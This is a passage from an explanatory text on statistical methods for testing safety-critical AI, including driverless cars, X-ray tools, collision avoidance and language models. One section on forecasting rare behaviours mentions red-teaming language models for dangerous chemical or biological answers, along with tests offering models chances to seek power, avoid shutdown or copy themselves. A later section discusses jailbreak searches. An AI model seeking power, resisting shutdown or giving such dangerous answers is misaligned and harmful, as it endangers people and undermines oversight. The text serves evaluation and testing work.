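Counting a more common event than deaths reduces the number of miles needed. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, suggests counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. By RAND's figures, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. This is sensible for a first assessment, but it assumes that the same share of crashes will be fatal as with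 human drivers. A car that avoids minor collisions but sometimes fails to see a stationary lorry when travelling at full speed could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still cause more deaths.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone can't show that software meets the most demanding safety targets. A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the software or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

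Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. So a year of failure-free operation can justify moderate confidence in the next year, but it provides very little evidence about the next thousand years.

Building the system from parts that are each easier to test does not remove the need for long tests, because the parts may fail together. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, the system fails once in 100 million hours. But, as with pseudo-oracles, the two programs may contain the same errors. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the system fails once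 in a million hours, 100 times as often. Measuring how often failures coincide would take about as much testing as the two-program design was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli rejected this approach for that reason. They also examined models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, and concluded that these too need excessive testing.

By this argument, a system may well have a failure rate of one in a billion hours without anyone being able to demonstrate it. The argument doesn't apply to every AI system, since the X-ray team's target of 1% is well within reach of testing. But it does apply to some driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, mention a likely target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. Demonstrating it takes 30 billion miles without a fatal event, or 96 years at Waymo's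 November pace.

### Starting from partial confidence

Strigini also co-wrote that 2020 paper, which offers a partial solution. Testers of a critical system usually know something about it before testing starts, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. They state a prior, meaning how probable they consider each possible failure rate, and update it as the test proceeds.

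Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer might defend "I am 90% confident that this car meets our goal", but not a precise probability for every failure rate from one in a thousand miles to one in a trillion. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities, and a prior chosen for convenience may be dangerously optimistic.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. In their main example, the company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and is 90% confident, before any road testing, that it has succeeded. It also assumes that no car can have a death rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many complete priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the final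 claim.

They prove that this worst prior puts all the probability on two failure rates. If nobody dies in the test, 90% goes on the goal itself, so the good cars are no better than promised. The remaining 10% goes on a rate just above the limit that the company wants to rule out, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. A short test without deaths would be enough to rule out a much more dangerous car.

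Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, which means odds of 19 to 1. It starts out 90% sure, or 9 to 1. A car that meets the goal has about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate has about a 47% chance. A car that meets the goal is therefore 2.1 times as likely to drive that far without a death, and 9 × 2.1 is about 19. So 69 million miles are enough, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. If the company were only 10% sure at the start, it would need 476 million.

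RAND's 95% limits how often an inadequate car would pass, while this 95% is the probability that the car is good enough, given the prior. Most of the company's confidence comes from the prior, since the 69 million miles raise it only from 90% to 95%.

So the 90% needs good evidence behind it, and a company that picks the figure because it makes the required mileage practical has none. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, such as a simple program that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods. They can then look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use, and lower the figure if the records are doubtful. Simulation runs without failures can add to the confidence.

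If one death occurs during the test, the same theorem raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the worst prior, a good car is now nearly perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car isn't good. And no number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is better than the original goal, because the company stated no belief about anything beyond that goal. Neither result seems wrong, but a company with real fatality data may find that its partial prior contains too little information to be useful.

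### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

Some language model failures affect only a small share of requests but still happen often, because models handle so many requests each day. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous information, record one answer to each, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such requests could still produce a harmful answer, which is 300 in every 100,000.

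In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. One can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate it for one specific harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. A model may refuse two requests in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other has one of one in a hundred.

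Most of the danger tends to come from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will contain more extreme ones. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fits a line to them on a suitable scale, and extends it to larger samples. Suppose the top request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top request in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. This gives about 0.2% for the top request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top one in 100,000. If p is the top request's elicitation probability, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this shape for many distributions, but not all.

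To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent real use. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings the errors were larger, averaging a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

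These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

The team also tried the method on multiple-choice questions that offered the model a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The requests varied in their system prompts, the instructions that a company uses to adapt a model to its product. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

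If such a forecast predicts trouble at 100,000 requests, the developer has good reason to fix the model before release. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use means a factor of a million. A developer also can't tell from ten points whether the line bends beyond them, and the test set may contain no example of the kind of request most likely to cause trouble.

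### Independent trials, an unchanged system and representative inputs

All these calculations assume that the oracle recognises a failure when it sees one. They also rest on three assumptions about the trials themselves.

Trials are not independent if they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 299 X-rays come from only 100 patients, with about three images each, and the tool either finds the collapsed lung in all of a patient's images or misses it in all of them. Counting patients instead of images gives 100 trials and an upper limit of almost 3% on the miss rate. It is less obvious what to count for cars, because one snowstorm or one faulty map can affect hundreds of vehicles on the same day. For language models, a thousand rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. When failures cluster, a run with no failures is more likely, so treating the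 trials as independent gives an upper limit that is too low.

The second assumption is that the system stays the same. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would have to run one software version for 46 weeks to collect 275 million miles. Data combined from many versions show their average performance, which may hide a recent decline. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate can still be a reasonable first approximation if simple safety subsystems, which change little, prevent most of the accidents. But they warn that changing the learned parts also changes which dangers those subsystems have to handle. The X-ray team can easily meet the assumption by leaving its tool unchanged for 30 days.

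Representative inputs are the hardest of the three to get. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 3% of collapsed lungs in patients lying down and 0.1% in everyone else. If 30% of collapsed lungs are in patients lying down, the overall miss rate is 0.97%, and the tool has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-image test. If patients lying down make up only 5% of the archive sample, that chance rises to 48%. Adding more images from the same archive wouldn't correct this. Deliberately picking difficult images would make the estimated miss rate too high.

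Jones and colleagues also assume that real requests resemble the test requests, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model. This weakens their forecasts most for deliberate misuse, the main subject of their experiments. Recent real requests would make a better test set, but they can't include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

Safety comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers depend on which miles are counted. RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all US roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, while Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety data come only from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has no occupants who could die in a crash. Comparing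 deaths per mile therefore makes Waymo look somewhat safer than it would if every seat were taken.

A large total of miles driven may include few of the kind that turns out to matter. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. By then the company had driven more than 300 million miles, but only the miles driven through freeway construction zones count as trials for a claim about those zones.

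## Measuring how much of the intended use has been tested

Unlike a large total such as Waymo's 300 million miles, a coverage figure can show which situations the tests have missed. It gives the share of a list that has been tested, and how useful it is depends mostly on the list, which may contain anything from lines of code to kinds of patient.

### Code coverage

For ordinary software, the list usually consists of the program's lines or branches. Full coverage means the tests ran all of them, but the program can still be wrong. In the shop program that charges €5 for delivery unless the order exceeds €50, an order of €20 and an order of €60 cover both branches. If the programmer had typed "at least €50" instead of "more than €50", both orders would still get the right charge, but an order of exactly €50 would wrongly get free delivery.

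Full code coverage means much less for a neural network. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. An untrained network runs the same code and would also score 100%, so the figure can't distinguish a good classifier from one that answers at random. Code coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary code around the network, such as the part of the X-ray tool that attaches flags to images.

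### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small computing units of a network, which combines numbers from earlier units and passes on the result. It counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, and

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

For example, a network of three neurons can detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Neuron A outputs the left pixel minus the right one, or 0 if the difference is negative. Neuron B does the same with right minus left. Neuron C adds the outputs of A and B, and the network reports an edge if C's output is above 0.5.

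| Left and right pixel | A | B | C | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Edge |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Edge |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | No edge |

With an activation threshold of 0.5, the test in the top row activates A and C, so coverage is two thirds. The middle row adds B, which raises coverage to 100%. The network answers both tests correctly but misses the faint edge in the bottom row, and a tool for collapsed lungs has to find faint edges. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. The bottom row alone gives a coverage of two thirds at a threshold of 0 and zero at a threshold of 0.5.

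Neuron coverage is based on the idea that different neurons respond to different features, so activating more neurons should test more of what the network has learned. *DeepXplore* offers some evidence for this. Two pictures of the same handwritten digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons on average, while pictures of different digits shared only 46. But the measure can miss combinations of features. The paper's example of an untested case is a face with a red nose that a network mistakes for a car. Pictures of a red car and a pale face would activate the "red" neuron and the "nose" neuron separately, which is enough for full coverage, without testing the two together.

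*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether sets of test images with higher neuron coverage find more faults, meaning that they contain more images that fool the network. The researchers took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. This gave them 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. The correlation between coverage and faults found was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 results, and negative in 33. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural-looking images.

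Earlier studies had been more favourable to structural coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults reported in those studies were probably found by deliberately searching for adversarial examples, not because coverage was high.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by whether it predicts how many faults the tests will find. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault covers less of the program than a hundred routine tests that all pass, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop measuring coverage. A good set of tests should include both routine and tricky cases. The objection is fair, but if coverage doesn't indicate how many faults the tests would find, the main reason for wanting a high score is gone, and a buyer learns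 little from a score of 95%.

The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied several coverage measures to open models such as BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that the models got wrong added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at detecting variety, since coverage rose as expected with more varied inputs in 26 of 33 setups. Neuron coverage may therefore help a team notice that its tests are all alike, though reading a sample of them might reveal this with less work.

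### Surprise coverage

Neuron coverage doesn't take the training data into account, although a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike that data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, therefore measure how far each test input is from the training data. They calculate the distance between two inputs from the neuron outputs that each produces. For a classifier, they measure from the test input to the nearest training example in the predicted class, and then from that example to the nearest one in any other class. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, so distances of 3 and 6 give a surprise of 0.5.

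To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into bins and calculates the percentage that contain at least one test input. With ten bins between 0 and 2, three images with surprise values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.55 fill two bins, so coverage is 20%. The tester has to choose the upper limit because a more surprising input can always be found. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value but wouldn't be a useful test.

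Unlike neuron coverage, surprise gives each input its own value, which helps developers choose what to add to the training data. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on adversarial examples with a wide range of surprise values, accuracy against such examples improved by up to 77.5%. Surprise coverage has been less useful for finding faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that one version of it correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.

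A simpler alternative is to rank inputs by how uncertain the network's output is. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared ways of ranking inputs so that people first label the ones the network is most likely to get wrong. Across 32,200 trained networks, ranking by uncertainty worked better than neuron coverage or surprise coverage. If the X-ray team can have radiologists label only 500 new images, it should probably include many of those with the most uncertain outputs. It also needs some others, because this ranking puts confident mistakes at the bottom.

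A more basic defect of some newer measures is that adding tests can lower the score. Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose outputs on two tests are +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10%.

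### Covering the conditions of use

Measuring coverage of the conditions of use doesn't require access to the network. The X-ray team has already divided its eight conditions into 31 bins, including ten hospitals, four makes of scanner and four age bands. It can count the single bins its tests have reached, the pairs, such as "lying down" with "poor image quality", or the triples.

| What the tests must cover | Number on the list | Fewest cases that could cover them |
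| --- | --- | --- |
| Single bins | 31 | 10 |
| Pairs | 397 | 40 |
| Triples | 2,785 | 160 |
| Full combinations | 17,280 | 17,280 |

Covering every pair takes at least 40 images, because there are 10 × 4 ways to pair a hospital with a make of scanner and each image can show only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 160, because the largest group of triples has 10 × 4 × 4 combinations. A few images can cover many pairs because each image covers 28.

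Testing pairs and triples makes sense because failures often require two or three conditions at once, and rarely all eight. *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* (Wotawa, 2021) describes a study that tested an automatic emergency braking function under combinations of driving conditions. Of 319 simulated cases, 9 ended in a crash and another 30 were critical. In one crash, the car braked for the vehicle in front, a pedestrian crossed safely from the left, and the car then hit another pedestrian coming from the right. A tester who varied one condition at a time could easily have missed this crash.

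The testers chose the 319 cases to cover combinations, and those combinations are unlikely to be equally common on the road. The 9 crashes, 3% of the cases, therefore don't show how often the braking function would crash on the road.

A perfect result is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the X-ray tool flags the collapsed lung in all 40 images of a minimal pair test. The test has only one image for each pair of hospital and scanner. If the tool missed 30% of collapsed lungs on one hospital's old scanner, it would still have a 70% chance of flagging that image. Pair coverage would be 100% even if the tool missed the image, because coverage counts every test the team ran, including those the tool failed.

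Coverage depends on how the team chooses the bins. Splitting the four age bands into eight would double the number of full combinations to 34,560 and raise the minimum for pairs from 40 to 80. Merging all body sizes into one band would make high coverage easier to reach, but the team would no longer know whether it had tested the tool on very large patients. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests dividing a bin until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. Nobody knows the failure rates in advance, so the team can only aim for this at first, but it can adjust the bins after a first round of tests. If the tool does much worse on patients over 80 than on those aged 65 to 80, the two groups should have separate bins.

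### Removing impossible combinations and testing the rest

If each hospital owns only one make of scanner, just 4,320 of the 17,280 combinations can occur. The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain, and Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a procedure. They mean it for safety-critical systems in general, though their worked example comes only from aviation:

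1. Group related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out which conditions depend on each other, either through physical laws or only statistically.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or can't lead to harm.
4. Divide what remains into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check that at least one test falls into every remaining combination, list those that are missing, and run tests for them.

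The example is VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous instruction. With bins of 30 feet for altitude and one second for time, there are 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues assume that the other aircraft flies level and leave out the previous instruction, which reduces the number to 192,000.

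They then apply two constraints. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft can't get dangerously close in the time left. For example, the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, so with ten seconds left, an altitude difference of more than about 630 feet is safe. The second removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer.

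The team already had 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations. These covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%, which shows how repetitive a large dataset can be. They covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations that the method considers necessary to test, or 2.6%. More than two thirds of the combinations they covered were therefore ones that the method considers unnecessary to test. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is more useful to an engineer than either percentage.

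Some of the reductions are better justified than others. An aircraft can't exceed its maximum climb rate, so the limit on altitude follows from physics. The assumption that other aircraft fly level is weaker, because many climb or descend, and full coverage would support no claim about those. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable. If 50 seconds remain and the pilot is descending away from the other aircraft, a wrong instruction to climb could create a collision risk. Whether such an encounter is harmless depends on the system under test, so excluding it assumes part of what the tests are supposed to show.

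### Following the usage distribution

Even complete coverage of the remaining combinations does not give a failure rate, because each combination counts once, however often it occurs. Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

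He therefore proposes assigning a probability to each combination and drawing test cases according to those probabilities. There are thousands of them, too many to estimate separately, so the tester states how common each single condition is and how some conditions depend on others, for instance that it tends to be warmer in summer. An algorithm then works out the probabilities of the combinations. For chatbots, whose uses are too varied to list, developers can get a similar sample by replaying real conversations.

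A team that has already tested by bins can also weight its results afterwards:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate) over all bins

The shares don't always have to be exact. If Germany had equal numbers of cats and dogs, the classifier's accuracy would be 90%, hardly different from 90.7%. The shares matter more when failure rates differ widely between bins. Suppose again that the X-ray tool misses 3% of collapsed lungs in patients lying down and 0.1% in everyone else. It meets the hospitals' 1% limit if 30% of patients with collapsed lungs are lying down, but not if 35% are. The team also needs enough images in each bin to estimate a failure rate, which a minimal pair test doesn't provide.

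Teams can also weight coverage by usage. If 60% of patients with a collapsed lung are standing, 30% are lying down and 10% are sitting, tests on standing and lying patients cover two of the three positions but 90% of the use. Nobody knows the shares for full combinations, but the Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough estimate of how much future use will involve combinations missing from a sample. The team takes a random sample from real use and counts the combinations that occur exactly once. If there are 120 among 1,000 images, about 12% of future images will show a combination that was not in the sample.

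A random sample of 299 cases has a 74% chance of missing a combination that occurs once in 1,000 cases. If failures on that combination would be fatal, the team should deliberately include it in the tests.

EASA's guidance asks for both properties: test data should be complete, and they should also be representative. A companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, deals with the second requirement. It compares the distribution of each condition in the test data with a target distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

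D = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the target share of each bin and Q is its share in the tests. D is 0 if they match. If 30% of real cases but only 5% of test cases are lying down, then D = 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.95), which is about 0.32. On the paper's suggested scale, a D from 0.30 to 0.50 is "poor", though these limits are rules of thumb, not regulation.

The check measures each condition separately, so it can miss a test set that combines conditions differently from real use. Suppose 30% of real patients are lying down, 30% of images are blurred, and the blurred images are always those of the patients lying down. A test set with the same percentages but no blurred images of patients lying down would get a perfect score on both conditions, even though it contains none of these hardest cases.

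The two requirements also conflict, because adding one test for each of the 74,415 missing aviation combinations would make rare encounters far too common in the data. Keeping two sets of tests is simpler. A random sample from real use can support a claim such as "the miss rate is below 1%", while a set built for coverage can support "we tried every listed combination at least once, and these are the ones that failed." Pooling the two sets without weights would support neither claim.

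### What a coverage figure hides

Conditions missing from the list don't affect a coverage figure. Since earlier lung surgery is not among the X-ray team's eight conditions, the tests could cover all 17,280 combinations without including a patient who has had a lung removed. Removing impossible combinations doesn't help, because it doesn't add any missing conditions.

Cases in the same bin can also differ in ways that matter. The "lying down" bin includes patients whose lung has collapsed completely and patients with a thin, barely visible layer of air. A single image of a complete collapse would cover the bin, even though the tool might miss every thin layer. Some autopilots behave differently when testers repeat exactly the same scenario, so one successful run is weak evidence for the rest of the bin.

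Finally, a test may reach the right situation without anyone checking the right property. If the X-ray team checks only whether the tool flags the image, it won't notice if the flag arrives after 40 minutes or the software attaches it to another patient's image. Stefani and colleagues cite a model in which a test finds an ordinary software fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches an output that someone can observe. Covering a bin meets only the first requirement, by running a test in that situation.

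In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that coverage include hazards, broken rules and known kinds of failure, as well as the objects in a scene and how they interact. For a car, the list might include "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" along with the rule that the car must stop in time. This ties each test to a property that someone has to check. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report an experiment showing that such coverage finds more faults.

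### Does coverage predict failures in use?

None of the studies discussed here compared a system's coverage before release with how often it failed afterwards. The faults they counted were adversarial examples, misclassified test images or crashes in simulation. Even in the laboratory, the results for neuron and surprise coverage are mostly poor. The result for Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to extract features from the inputs and then counts combinations of those features, is more encouraging. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with finding faults, though these too were faults found in testing rather than after release.

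A proper study would need many similar systems, measured with the same list and bins, and reliable records of their failures in use. It would also have to separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of tests, since larger sets of tests usually have higher coverage and find more faults anyway. Driverless taxi companies might one day have suitable data, but there are few such companies, and each defines its conditions of use differently.

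Until someone does such a study, coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for scoring a system. If the X-ray team's tests contain no images from one of the ten hospitals, the team has no direct evidence about the tool's performance there, and it knows which images to collect next.

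## Searching for failures on purpose

With random sampling or a coverage list, the tester chooses which tests to run before seeing any results. A tester can instead use each result to choose the next test. If a simulated car misses a pedestrian by 3 metres, the tester makes the pedestrian step out slightly sooner and tries again. This can quickly find failures that random testing would take millions of runs to reach, but the failures found this way don't show how often the system fails.

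### Adaptive stress testing

Such a search usually works as a loop:

1. Propose a test case.
2. Run the system on it.
3. Score how close the system came to failing.
4. Adjust the next proposal, usually towards the cases that scored highest.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, trying something quite different now and then.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used this loop on prototypes of ACAS X. Like VerticalCAS, ACAS X is software that tells pilots when to climb or descend. The team counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No such software can prevent every near-collision, because pilots need time to react and would stop trusting a system that warned them about every remote danger. So the team looked for the most likely ways a near-collision could still happen.

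Each test was a simulated encounter lasting up to 50 seconds. The starting positions were fixed, and the simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X after a delay of five seconds for a first instruction. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A statistical model based on radar data from US airspace gave the probability of each manoeuvre, and each encounter received a score:

score = sum of log(probability of each manoeuvre) + a fixed reward for a near-collision, or − the closest distance if there was none

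The search uses the distance between the aircraft to move toward failures. It scores a miss of 800 feet higher than a miss of 3,000 feet, although ACAS X passes both encounters. Without the probabilities, the search would tend to return unrealistic failures, since an oncoming car, for example, can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment.

The search built a tree of possible manoeuvres, returning most often to branches that had scored well, with a bonus for branches it had rarely tried. It didn't need access to the internals of ACAS X, which the team had only as a compiled program. The search chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter.

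The team ran 2,000 rounds of search from each of 100 starting positions and found near-collisions from 18 of them. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one near-collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions from 25 of 100 positions. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to give all three pilots the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

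Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass, leaving no time for any instruction to help. Where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

The method can also compare two systems by looking for encounters that one handles and the other doesn't. The team searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. This is a good way to check whether an update has introduced new faults, even when the new version is safer overall.

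### Searching for a language model's mistakes

Adaptive stress testing has since spread to driving and language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree search to find questions that a language model gets wrong. The search starts with questions from an existing test. At each step it picks an earlier question, preferring those whose follow-ups have often produced mistakes but also trying ones it has rarely followed up. Another language model then writes a new question, either a close variant or one on a topic that the search has not covered. This second model can use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter to check the reference answer.

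The search uses the share of follow-up questions that the model got wrong, because a wrong answer has no obvious "miss distance". This works if mistakes cluster. For example, a model that confuses two historical treaties once will probably confuse them again when the question uses different names and dates.

The probability of a case matters less when attackers can choose the inputs in real use. Testers can give low priority to an aircraft encounter that happens once in a billion years. But if a strange-looking prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, attackers will look for it and share it, even if it is rare in ordinary conversation. Searches for jailbreaks therefore have good reason to ignore how common a prompt is.

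### Why the failures found give no failure rate

The 18 in 100 above overstates how often ACAS X fails, because the search tried up to 2,000 ways to make each encounter go wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a plain simulation of nearly 6 million encounters in which a later version had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700.

The number of failures found also doesn't show which of two systems is more reliable. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in 22 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it act as an agent. They found 87 failures with the model Kimi K3, more than with 17 of the other combinations. But when they ran agents on the same five tasks, with 18 trials each, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22%. That 22% isn't its failure rate in real use, because they had picked tasks that separated good agents from bad ones.

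Importance sampling can turn such results into a failure rate. The tester gives each case a weight:

weight = probability of the case in real use ÷ probability that the search picks it

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose it rains heavily during 1% of real driving but in half of 1,000 simulated drives, and the car fails in 50 of the 500 rainy drives and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%. Each rainy drive has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%.

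This method reduces the number of simulations most when failures are rare. To estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, a tester needs to see roughly 100 failures, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 either way by chance. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million plain simulations. If a sampler makes failures 10,000 times more common, one run in 100 fails, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, which equals the original rate of one in a million.

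This assumes the weights are equal. Suppose the sampler makes one kind of failure only 100 times more common, so each such failure has a weight of 0.01. If one turns up alongside 99 ordinary failures, it contributes about half the estimate. If we repeated the test and no such failure turned up, the estimate would be about half as large.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to language models, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Failures were concentrated in certain versions of a problem. In a problem involving juggling balls, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

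The sampler began by choosing all names and numbers equally often. Over ten rounds, it shifted towards the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong. In the best case, this gave the same precision as plain sampling with 156 times fewer runs. Most gains were much smaller, and there was almost no gain where failures were spread out. The method distinguished models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one problem, using the majority vote of 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another small model, failed 0.061% of the time.

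Those rates apply to problems in which every name and number is equally likely, but users don't ask about them equally often. Importance weights can correct for this only if the tester already has a usage distribution. Nobody knows how often users would ask each question that ProbeLLM writes, so its results can't be weighted to give a failure rate.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the sampler has some chance of picking every case that can fail. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, but 40% of failures involve low sun and the sampler never picks low-sun cases. The estimate will settle at 0.6 in a million. More runs will only narrow the error margin around this wrong number, and nothing in the results will show that it is wrong.

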